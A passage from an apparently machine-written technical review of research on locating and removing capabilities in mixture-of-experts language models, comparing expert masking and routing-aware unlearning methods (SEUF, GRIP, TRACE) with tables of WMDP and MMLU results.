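| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | fail | fail |

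Arabic passes both rules. Its worst side damage is 0.43, well below the basic limit of 0.60 (a third of 1.80) and also below the strict limit of 0.58 (a third of 1.73, the low end of the target interval). Spanish passes the basic rule by 0.002 nats, as its side damage and its limit (a third of 1.29) both round to 0.43. It fails the strict rule because the low end of its interval is 1.23, which lowers the limit to 0.41. Code fails the basic rule because its side damage of 0.17 exceeds the limit of 0.16 (a third of 0.49), by 0.009 before rounding.

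Three groups therefore pass the basic rule and only one passes the strict rule. Four groups would pass the basic rule if the cut-off allowed side damage of up to half the target damage, and none would if it allowed only up to a fifth.

Five of the six groups did more damage to their own subject than random groups did, so high lift identified experts that mattered, but it did not predict selectivity. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because a router can easily detect its distinct script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share much of their computation. However, Chinese clearly failed to separate even though it also has its own script.

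Deleting even the Arabic group would harm the rest of the model. Masking it raised perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, but also raised perplexity on English by about 54 per cent (the side damage of 0.43 nats). Some of that side damage would probably come from removing any eighth of the routed experts, but the developer would still have to accept it. The rule compares the two kinds of damage and sets no limit on either, so a group can pass even if deleting it makes the model much worse at everything else.

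### Verdicts that change with the metric

The table's mathematics figures are based on the probability the model assigned to reference solutions. Salomone and colleagues also had the model solve problems itself. Masking the mathematics group lowered the model's accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests reasoning in many subjects. Side damage was about 70 per cent of target damage, compared with 22 per cent when measured by probability. They attribute the increase to shared reasoning. Solving an MMLU-Pro question requires a chain of reasoning, which the mathematics experts apparently support, while assigning a probability to a short answer requires much less.

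However, the accuracy samples were small. The 16-point fall on MATH-500 is four problems out of 25, and the 11 points on MMLU-Pro are about nine questions out of 80. The 70 per cent figure is therefore very rough, but it is still a reason to doubt the clean result from probabilities.

Masking the code group had no effect on accuracy across 60 HumanEval problems, but it raised the error in predicting the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect for any of the three abilities. It also raised the error on mathematical text by 0.62 nats. The experts clearly help the model process code, but they aren't selective by this metric either. It is still unclear whether the model needs them to write working programs, since 60 problems are too few to rule out a small loss. The Spanish result depended on the choice of text. Masking the Spanish group appeared selective on a standard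 set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia the damage to Arabic reached the limit.

Metrics disagreed even more sharply in experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues masked experts that the router used mainly for one language, then gave the model school mathematics problems in eight languages. When they masked the French experts in the late layers, accuracy on the French problems rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.0 per cent, but the share of answers written in French fell from 88.0 to 3.6 per cent. Someone who counted only correct answers would conclude that the experts did nothing, even though the model had almost stopped writing French.

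In the early layers, masking a language's experts cut accuracy in Bengali from 84.8 to 53.6 per cent and in Swahili from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent, while the other languages lost an average of 2.7 and 1.6 points respectively. The ratios between these losses are far better than one third, though an average can hide one badly damaged language. The same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points in Spanish and 0.8 in English, even though English and Chinese had the most experts. Common material may therefore get its own experts first, as the theory of module formation suggests, even if the model depends on them little. In this model, the two rare languages depended most on their experts. That is encouraging for removing rare capabilities, although virology, unlike a language, mostly lacks its own vocabulary.

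### How far the Command A+ result reaches

Salomone and colleagues ran their method on a positive control, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier research had already found separate groups. Sets of experts for different languages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with sets for tasks. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its languages and abilities shared far more experts. The control shows that the method can detect separate groups in routing, but it provides little evidence about the ablation stage. Chen, Cai and colleagues' results for Bengali and Swahili provide some of that evidence. Salomone and colleagues ran no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, so the rate of false positives is unknown.

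Command A+ normally runs with weights compressed to four bits, which might have blurred the differences between experts. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations at full precision. The effect on Arabic was 1.81 nats, compared with 1.80 at four bits, and Arabic was again the only group to pass the strict rule. Spanish now failed the basic rule too, by 0.015.

The remaining limitations are more serious. The threshold from random groups is based on about ten draws, and the full test covered one model. The table's figure for worst side damage includes only subjects of the same type, such as other languages when a language group is masked. A language group could therefore pass even if masking it ruined the model's mathematics. The tests did not include any dangerous capability.

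Another limit is how the experts were grouped. The Arabic and Spanish groups share two experts, which the paper identifies only by number (30 and 86), without giving a layer. This suggests that each group is one set of 16 numbers masked in all 32 layers. But expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. If the groups were formed this way, they probably mixed specialised experts with unrelated ones, and choosing the experts separately for each layer might produce cleaner results.

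### Do routing statistics identify the experts that matter?

Masking every possible group would take far too long, so researchers use routing statistics to decide which experts to test or delete. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese checked whether four such statistics predict an expert's importance: how often the router uses the expert, the average size of its activity, how much that activity varies, and its average routing weight when active.

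They tested each statistic in five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations. At 200 token positions per combination, they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the output of the top-ranked one, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic reflects how much an expert matters, zeroing the top-ranked expert should usually worsen the prediction more.

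No statistic was reliably predictive in any of the 60 combinations. The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and the largest value was below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a value of 0.23 would mean the top-ranked expert mattered more at about 59 per cent of positions, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most values were much smaller, and many had the wrong sign.

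To check the method, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them at that token. This produced a $d$ of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, which they take as evidence that the test can detect a real signal. One of the four statistics reached a similar value, 0.222, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, but they rejected that result because a second statistical test did not confirm it at the corrected threshold. The check in OLMoE's last layer would fail by the same standard, since its second test gave a p-value of 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01.

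With 200 positions per combination, the study could also have missed weak effects. It is good evidence that these statistics are poor guides to what happens at a single token. It does not show that lift is useless for finding subject groups, because it used general encyclopaedia text and removed one expert at a time. In Command A+, masking groups with high lift hurt performance on their own subjects more than masking random groups did. But heavy use was a poor sign of importance in that model too. Masking the 32 experts most shared across subjects lowered the MMLU-Pro score by about 11 points, no more than masking the 16 mathematics experts did.

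### Why redundancy makes pruning look safe and removal hard

When Engmann, Adriano and Giese removed seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE, the average error at the affected token rose by at most 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers, but by 0.431 nats in the last. For the worst-hit 5 per cent of tokens in the last layer, the error rose by at least 2.6 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token fell to about a fourteenth of its original value or less.

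Pruning counts as successful if the model still works afterward, so if nearly any deletion in the early layers is harmless, nearly any rule for choosing experts will seem to succeed. Engmann and colleagues argue that existing pruning methods work in such models for this reason, rather than because the statistics identify dispensable experts.

Suppose four of a layer's 128 experts each hold a full copy of one skill, and the router can use any of them. An engineer deletes 16 experts at random. The chance that all four copies are among them is

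$$\frac{\binom{16}{4}}{\binom{128}{4}} = \frac{1{,}820}{10{,}668{,}000} \approx 0.00017$$

or about 1 in 5,900. The engineer will almost certainly find the skill intact and call the pruning safe. A developer who wants to remove the skill has to find all four copies, and deleting three achieves nothing. Testing the experts one at a time doesn't help, because each deletion leaves three copies and so appears to have no effect.

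Experts are rarely exact copies, but their combined outputs can still be similar. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compares different selections of experts for the same hidden state in models made by merging others. Its similarity measure is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The experts that entered and left the selection had an average similarity below 0.1, even when each was paired with its closest match, but the layer's combined outputs had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Experts that appear in both selections explain part of this, but random selections with the same overlap scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. A router can therefore replace an expert with a quite different one while the layer's output keeps nearly the same direction. The size of the output could still change, and the paper does not claim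 that the model's behaviour stays the same.

An early layer may also tolerate the loss of many experts because each one adds little at any one token, rather than because the others can do the same job. In OLMoE, removing one expert in the last layer moved the hidden state about 41 times as far as removing one in the first layer. The capability may then be spread over many layers that each contribute a little, which is a different problem for the developer than redundancy within a layer.

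Experts are not interchangeable throughout a model. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) replaced the router's choices in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with random ones, and perplexity rose from 6.6 to 117. Keeping the router's choices but weighting the chosen experts equally raised it only to about 10. These results are compatible with those from OLMoE, where experts were removed at only one layer for one token and were not replaced by unsuitable ones.

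Experiments on single experts give mixed results. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, raised the probability of religious words about sevenfold by pushing tokens towards the experts that those words normally use. But removing one such expert, when the router had selected it without intervention, lowered that probability by only 0.26 percentage points more than removing a comparison expert, and the confidence interval included zero. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a model with a different kind of router and found a single expert with a large effect. Zeroing it cut the probability of "brain" after the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. This was the largest of their single-expert effects, so it doesn't show how large a typical effect is.

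Training also affects how redundant experts are. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures how much error rises when one expert's output is set to zero. In a small model with 128 experts, this rise was 2.3 times as large after training on the same data 32 times as after training on it once. With 16 experts, it was only 1.1 times as large. Dropout made the rise smaller, although it had helped separate the channels in Qian and colleagues' small dense networks. A technique that helps separate modules in one kind of network may therefore make them more replaceable in another.

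Well-known facts may be the hardest to remove. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) locates the experts behind single facts with questions that a model can answer in some languages but not others. Switching off those experts disrupted answers more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. The method worked markedly less well for questions the model could answer in more than 80 per cent of the languages.

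### Mixture-of-experts and dense models compared

If MoE models store knowledge more redundantly than dense ones, dividing a model into experts could make capabilities harder to remove. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. It used 906 word pairs covering 12 kinds of relation, such as country and capital, and counted how often the correct word was among each model's ten most likely answers.

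To rank neurons, they calculated how much each one's output $v$ raises the log-probability of the correct word $w$ when added to the hidden state $x$:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

They did the same for the neurons in the attention layers. Then they masked the most important components and measured how much of the score each model lost.

| Masked components | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo-7B (dense) |
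|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer. OLMoE has 256 heads and OLMo-7B has 1,024, so masking ten heads disabled a larger share of OLMoE's heads, yet it did much less damage than in OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse models distribute knowledge more widely.

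The difference between the models may not come from the experts, because OLMoE also trained on about twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. Each token also passes through only an eighth of OLMoE's experts, so a list of neurons that matter across all the facts could include many that are inactive for any given fact. OLMoE's learning was also more concentrated than the dense model's, even though removing its top neurons did less damage. During training, about half of all gains in neuron importance went to the top 1 per cent of OLMoE's feed-forward neurons, compared with about a quarter in the dense model.

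Wang and colleagues measured how much the deletions reduced performance, but not whether they were selective. A dense model that loses nearly all its factual knowledge when 1 per cent of its neurons are deleted is fragile, but that fragility doesn't make it easy to remove only one subject. The study does suggest that a small deletion is less likely to remove knowledge completely from an MoE model than from a dense one.

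### What remains possible after a failed test

A group can fail the selectivity test because masking it does too little damage to the target capability or too much damage to others. In Command A+, masking the general-reasoning group did less damage than random groups could do. The model may have had substitutes for those experts, or selecting by lift may have picked the wrong ones, so a larger or better-chosen group might still work. The Chinese group mattered for Chinese, but masking it did too much damage to English. Adding more experts would probably make that worse, so a developer would need to target Chinese more narrowly.

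Experts can also be tested at the level of individual neurons. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of the channels in some experts carry negligible information, which masking a whole expert cannot reveal. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the tenth of expert neurons that mattered most for code, scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4 per cent or less in all six models. Deleting the neurons for mathematics lowered scores on school problems to about 1 per cent or less.

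Random deletions of the same size did far less damage, so the models needed these neurons. But the researchers tested each deletion only on its own subject, and they also deleted neurons that other subjects shared, so the results don't show whether the damage was limited to that subject. The form of the text used to find the neurons again made a difference. In three of the models, deleting the neurons most active in ordinary Chinese text left scores of 46 to 77 per cent on Chinese multiple-choice tests, while deleting those found with multiple-choice questions left scores of 27 to 47 per cent.

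Further training can also move some of a capability into new experts when it has no group of its own. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added eight experts to each layer of an MoE model called Intern-S2 and trained it to use them for hazardous biology. The expanded model scored 79.4 per cent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25. Deleting eight random original experts per layer left the score at 78.9 per cent, while deleting the added ones lowered it to 64.3. The general-knowledge score fell by less than one point. Most of the hazardous knowledge therefore stayed in the original parts of the model, but training had made some of it removable.

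## Unlearning inside selected experts

Deleting an expert also removes whatever it contributes to unrelated text. Unlearning can be more precise because it changes the weights inside an expert, so it could in principle remove one subject without disabling the rest of the expert. But researchers developed it for dense networks, which have no router. In an MoE model, the router may start sending tokens to different experts during unlearning.

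### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights that the method may change, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

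The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction error, so training makes the model predict the forget text increasingly badly. Gradient difference adds a retain loss to this. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a forget loss that levels off once the model gives the forget text a much lower probability than it did originally, which prevents the error from growing without limit. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states at one layer instead of on predictions. It pushes those of forget text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those of retain text close to where they were.

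Researchers usually test hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and general knowledge with MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Both offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to 25 per cent and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried all four methods on two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense models. The MoE models generally forgot less of the target material and lost more general knowledge than the dense models. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on the cybersecurity questions from 41.9 to 29.5 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8 to 33.9 per cent. The model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on questions unrelated to the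 forget set.

### Expert selection shift

To find out why, Zhuang and colleagues recorded which experts the router picked for the forget text during unlearning. Before unlearning, six to nine of the 64 experts in each DeepSeek layer handled most of that text. As the forget loss fell, the router's choices overlapped less and less with the original ones, a change called expert selection shift.

Suppose expert A stores knowledge of a certain computer exploit and expert B does not. Training can make the model worse at predicting text about the exploit by changing A's weights, or by changing the router so that it sends the text to B. Both changes lower the forget loss. But if the router changes, A keeps its knowledge and no longer receives the forget tokens that could change it, while further training damages B, even though B doesn't contain the knowledge.

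Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, argue that it is easier to lower the forget loss by changing the router than by changing the experts, because one small matrix controls access to every expert in a layer. That matrix has about 262,000 weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main test model. They also report that the unlearning loss had larger gradients for the router than for the experts.

Freezing the router's weights doesn't solve the problem. When Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the experts alone, Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score fell to 32.4 per cent, slightly lower than when the router could change too. A router selects experts based on the hidden state it receives as well as its own weights. Changing experts in early layers alters the hidden states that reach later layers, so the routers there select different experts.

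Zhu and colleagues measured the shift with routing stability, the average Jaccard overlap between the experts picked before and after unlearning. They calculated it on the retain set, where the router's choices ought to stay the same. If $m$ of the 8 experts chosen for a token are unchanged, the two selections contain $16 - m$ different experts in total, so

$$J = \frac{m}{16 - m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m = \frac{16J}{1 + J}$$

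Ordinary RMU had a routing stability of 0.43, which corresponds to about 4.8 unchanged experts out of 8. With a frozen router, stability was 0.57, or about 5.8 experts. (The conversion is approximate because the score is an average over many tokens.) Unlearning therefore replaced about 3.2 experts per token when the router could change and 2.2 when it could not. In this model, most of the shift on retain text occurred without a change to the router's weights, so the shortcut of changing the router is only part of the explanation. Freezing the router also did not protect general knowledge, since the MMLU score was 32 per cent with a frozen router and 35 per cent with one that could change.

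Other evidence suggests that the damage depends heavily on the method and its settings. Jin and colleagues applied ordinary RMU, with tuned hyperparameters, to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer MoE model. The cybersecurity score fell from 57.6 to 27.5 per cent, while MMLU fell only from 82.4 to 81.8. The model also lost about nine points on school mathematics problems, whereas gradient ascent left all three MoE models they tested unable to solve any. Ordinary unlearning can therefore work much better in an MoE model than the earlier results suggest, and some of the improvements reported for specialised methods may reflect weak baselines.

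### SEUF: changing one expert

Zhuang and colleagues responded to expert selection shift by confining unlearning to a single expert. Their method, SEUF, first gives each expert an affinity score for the forget set:

$$s_i = \frac{u_{i1} + u_{i2} + \dots + u_{iN}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of texts in the sample, and $u_{ij}$ is the average share that the router gives expert $i$ over the tokens of text $j$, counting zero for tokens where it doesn't pick that expert. If the router picks an expert for half of the tokens and gives it an average share of 0.4 on those tokens, the expert's affinity is 0.2. A sample of 100,000 tokens was enough for a stable ranking. The top six experts in each layer overlapped by 94 per cent with those found using the whole forget set.

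SEUF then changes only the expert with the highest affinity in the whole model, together with that expert's row of router weights. This is 0.06 per cent of the parameters, or roughly 9 million in models of this size. To keep the router sending forget text to the chosen expert, SEUF also adds an anchor loss:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i (g_i - a_i)^2$$

where $g_i$ is the share that the router gives expert $i$ at a token, and $a_i$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all the others. If the router gives the chosen expert a share of 0.64 and one other expert 0.24, the loss is 0.36² + 0.24², or about 0.19. If it drops the chosen expert and gives two others 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 1.34.

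The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last row is from a control experiment where the researchers picked the expert at random.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
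| NPO | 34.5 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| NPO with SEUF | 32.0 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF preserved more general knowledge in every comparison, often by a wide margin, at a similar level of forgetting. Why it works is less certain. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the anchor loss from a run on DeepSeek, the MMLU score fell only from 54.9 to 54.4 per cent and forgetting was just as complete. Nearly all of the benefit in that run came from restricting the update to one expert. Because the earlier layers are not updated, the hidden states reaching that expert's router cannot drift.

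The random control also weakens the claim that SEUF finds the expert where the knowledge is stored. On the hazardous-knowledge test, unlearning in a random expert of DeepSeek worked about as well as unlearning in the chosen one (27.2 against 28.6 per cent, where lower is better), though it lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 points more. On Qwen1.5-MoE, unlearning in the chosen expert clearly worked better. It also worked better for both models on RWKU, a test of facts about well-known people. Zhuang and colleagues ran every experiment only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

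A comparison on DeepSeek points the same way. The researchers took the top expert from each layer, ranked these experts by affinity, and applied unlearning to several of them, one at a time. They then compared MMLU scores at about the same level of forgetting. Five of the experts, with affinities from 0.211 down to 0.094, gave scores within half a point of each other. Only the lowest-ranked experts did much worse, and the last one reduced MMLU to 23.6 per cent. If the knowledge were stored in one expert, changing experts in four other layers should not have worked equally well.

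Zhuang and colleagues also optimised 400 adversarial prompts to make the unlearned DeepSeek model reveal facts about well-known people. The score stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the router still favoured the chosen expert. The forgetting therefore withstood one strong kind of prompting, but the model may still contain the knowledge.

### GRIP: constraining the router

SEUF penalizes routing changes, but training can still make them if they lower the forget loss enough to outweigh the penalty. GRIP, by Zhu and colleagues, rules out certain changes to the router and lets all the experts change.

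The simplest constraint would keep every expert's score the same for every retain token. This is stricter than necessary, because the selection stays the same as long as no unselected expert overtakes a selected one. GRIP therefore treats the two groups differently. If $x_i$ is the hidden state of retain token $i$ and $\Delta\theta_j$ is the change to expert $j$'s row of router weights, then

$$\Delta\theta_j \cdot x_i = 0 \quad \text{if the router picked expert } j \text{ for token } i$$

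$$\Delta\theta_j \cdot x_i \le \tau_{ij} \quad \text{otherwise}$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest score among the selected experts. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks two. The scores of 2 and 1 must stay the same. The third expert's score can rise by less than 1 and the fourth's by less than 2, and both can fall by any amount.

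Checking these conditions on the whole retain set at every step would be too slow, so one version of GRIP checks them on the current batch. It removes the part of each router update that would change a selected expert's score, then corrects updates that would let an unselected expert outscore a selected one. Training takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary unlearning.

The other version runs unlearning without constraints and repairs the routers afterwards. For each layer, it calculates new router weights that reproduce the original scores as closely as possible from the changed hidden states. This takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning and corrects drift that freezing the router does not correct. If a layer's hidden states have changed too much for the repair to work, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the training-time constraint for that layer.

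Each method was stopped at roughly the same WMDP score, so that none could look better just by removing less knowledge. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored about 70 per cent on MMLU before unlearning.

| Method | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Routing stability | Experts unchanged out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26 | 32 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| with SEUF | 27 | 44 | 0.90 | 7.6 |
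| with GRIP during training | 24 | 51 | 0.94 | 7.8 |
| with GRIP after training | 26 | 55 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| RMU | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| with SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 | 7.5 |
| with GRIP during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 7.8 |
| with GRIP after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 | 8.0 |

With GRIP, routing stability was at least 0.94 for every forget loss tested, which means about 7.75 of the 8 experts stayed the same. Without it, stability fell as low as 0.21, or about 2.8 of the 8. With gradient difference, GRIP's repair restored almost every routing choice, but the model still lost about 15 points on MMLU. That loss must come largely from changes inside the experts or elsewhere in the network.

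GRIP also did better than SEUF on Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models that SEUF's developers used. With RMU, GRIP's two versions scored 61 and 63 per cent on MMLU, compared with 53 for SEUF. Both GRIP scores exceed the 59.8 per cent that Zhuang and colleagues reported for the model before unlearning, presumably because the two teams ran MMLU differently, so the papers' absolute scores are not comparable.

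In a test of forgetting news articles, a model trained with ordinary RMU scored 14.2 on questions about articles it was supposed to remember. GRIP raised this to about 40, close to the 44.6 of a dense reference model. But with gradient difference in place of RMU, no method scored above 11.4.

Zhu and colleagues also compared different constraints. Fixing every expert's score on retain text preserved slightly more general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 68 per cent, but left the WMDP score at 38. The router apparently needs some freedom for the model to forget. Constraining only the routing of forget text gave an MMLU score of 41 per cent. GRIP therefore constrains the retain text, so high routing stability does not show that forget text still reaches its original experts. The claim that GRIP erases knowledge instead of redirecting tokens needs separate evidence.

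Zhu and colleagues therefore checked for residual knowledge that the ordinary WMDP score might miss. In this check, accuracy rose by 11 points after ordinary unlearning (from 26 to 37 per cent), 8 after SEUF and 3 after GRIP. These figures are differences in accuracy, although the paper sometimes describes them as the percentage of forgotten questions recovered. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so an 11-point rise implies that the model could answer about 15 per cent of the questions from knowledge that had seemed to be gone.

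The researchers regard GRIP's 3 points as within the noise. They tested only the version that constrains the router during training, so it is unclear how much knowledge remains when the routers are repaired afterwards. Presenting the questions in different ways, which requires no access to the model's internals, raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points after ordinary unlearning, 8.5 after SEUF and 4.5 after GRIP, compared with 2.5 in a dense model.

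GRIP does not formally guarantee that routing will stay the same. Its target is also debatable, since it preserves the original model's routing, which the forget data helped to shape. A model trained without the forget data might route the retain text differently. Zhu and colleagues accept this target because training such a model for comparison would take too much compute, but they note that the difference could matter if the forget set is large or closely related to the retain set.

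### TRACE: protecting the experts that unlearning affects most

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace the damage to a different cause. An expert receives a gradient only from tokens that the router sends to it. If the retain set is general text and the forget set is about virology, some experts may see many forget tokens and hardly any retain tokens. With gradient difference, the gradient for expert $j$ is

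$$\nabla_j = -\,p_j^f \, \bar{g}_j^f + \lambda \, p_j^r \, \bar{g}_j^r$$

where $p_j^f$ and $p_j^r$ are the fractions of forget and retain tokens that the expert handles, and $\bar{g}_j^f$ and $\bar{g}_j^r$ are its average gradients on those tokens.

An expert might handle 30 per cent of the forget tokens and 2 per cent of the retain tokens. If the average gradients are equal in size and $\lambda$ is 1, the pressure to forget is 15 times as strong as the pressure to preserve. Setting $\lambda$ to 15 would balance the two for this expert. But for an expert that handles 6 per cent of both kinds of token, the pressure to preserve would then be 15 times as strong as the pressure to forget, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits both experts.

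The method that Xie and colleagues propose, TRACE, first selects experts that handle an unusually large fraction of the forget tokens. It uses a standard rule for outliers:

$$\tau = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of $p_j^f$ over all experts. If the quartiles were 4 and 10 per cent, TRACE would select every expert that handles at least 19 per cent of the forget tokens. It updates only those experts.

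It then gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach the selected experts. The weights $\alpha$ minimise

$$\left\lVert \frac{M^{\top}\alpha}{N_r} - p^f \right\rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert \alpha - 1 \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with every } \alpha_i \ge 1$$

$M$ records which of the selected experts each of the $N_r$ retain tokens activates. The first term is small when each selected expert's weighted share of retain tokens matches its share of forget tokens. The second term keeps the weights from becoming too large. In the example, a perfect match would need a weight of about 15 on retain tokens that reach the neglected expert, but the second term would make the actual weight smaller. On one benchmark, this step added about 5 per cent to the training time.

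The next table shows average accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and accuracy on MMLU, both in per cent. The ESFT method selects several experts in every layer by affinity.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
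| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| ESFT | 28.3 | 53.2 | 24.9 | 51.0 |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| TRACE, selection and reweighting | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

TRACE lowered MMLU by only about one point in both models. Ordinary gradient difference left Qwen1.5-MoE below chance on MMLU, so the model's low WMDP score reflects general damage rather than selective forgetting. Most of TRACE's advantage over that baseline comes from choosing the experts. Reweighting raised MMLU by one point on Qwen1.5-MoE and two on DeepSeek, and it also raised WMDP slightly in both models. These results are surprising if uneven protection is the main cause of the damage.

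Reweighting made a larger difference when Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B forget the text of the Harry Potter books. It raised the score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0, but it also raised the score on knowledge the model was supposed to forget from 7.4 to 10.7. The retained score was higher than the original model's 62.5 because the retain set came from a fan encyclopaedia about the same books and the model learned from it.

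Xie and colleagues also found more direct support for their explanation. When they replaced the general retain text with text about biology and cybersecurity, ordinary gradient difference did about as well as TRACE without selecting any experts. The router sent this text along paths more like those of the forget text, so the experts that the forgetting objective pushed hardest also got more protection from the retain text. A developer with a carefully chosen retain set may therefore gain little from expert selection. Xie and colleagues did not test for residual knowledge or try to restore what the models had forgotten, so the results show only that TRACE lowers test scores with little damage to other abilities.

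### One expert or many

Zhuang and colleagues concluded that unlearning a single expert works best, while Zhu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues recommend changing several. The evidence for a single expert comes from gradient ascent experiments on DeepSeek and Qwen1.5-MoE, which compared MMLU scores at about the same level of forgetting. On DeepSeek, the score was 51.0 per cent after changing one expert, 46.5 after changing six in the same layer, and 28.5 after changing three in different layers. Changing the shared experts along with the best single expert lowered the score to 35.5, as expected, since every token passes through the shared experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, where the forget set described well-known people, the score was 57.1 per cent after changing one expert, 37.0 after changing three in the same layer, and 25.7 after changing six.

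Zhuang and colleagues suggest that changes in different layers interfere with each other, but on Qwen1.5-MoE, changing groups of experts from different layers did less damage than changing groups from a single layer. Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss, so a simpler explanation may be that each extra expert gets worse at predicting text, with nothing to protect its other functions. This can't be the full explanation either, because ESFT also changed experts in every layer by gradient ascent and did about as well as SEUF on DeepSeek. The two methods were also nearly equal on Mixtral, a larger model, where ESFT scored 63.9 per cent on MMLU and SEUF scored 63.6 per cent. Settings such as the learning rate may have mattered as much as the number of experts.

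Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3-30B-A3B, varying the number of experts and the type of router constraint separately. The soft constraint was a penalty like SEUF's, and the hard constraint was the one GRIP uses.

| Router constraint | Experts changed | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Accuracy regained in the residual-knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | One | 25 | 58 | 8 points |
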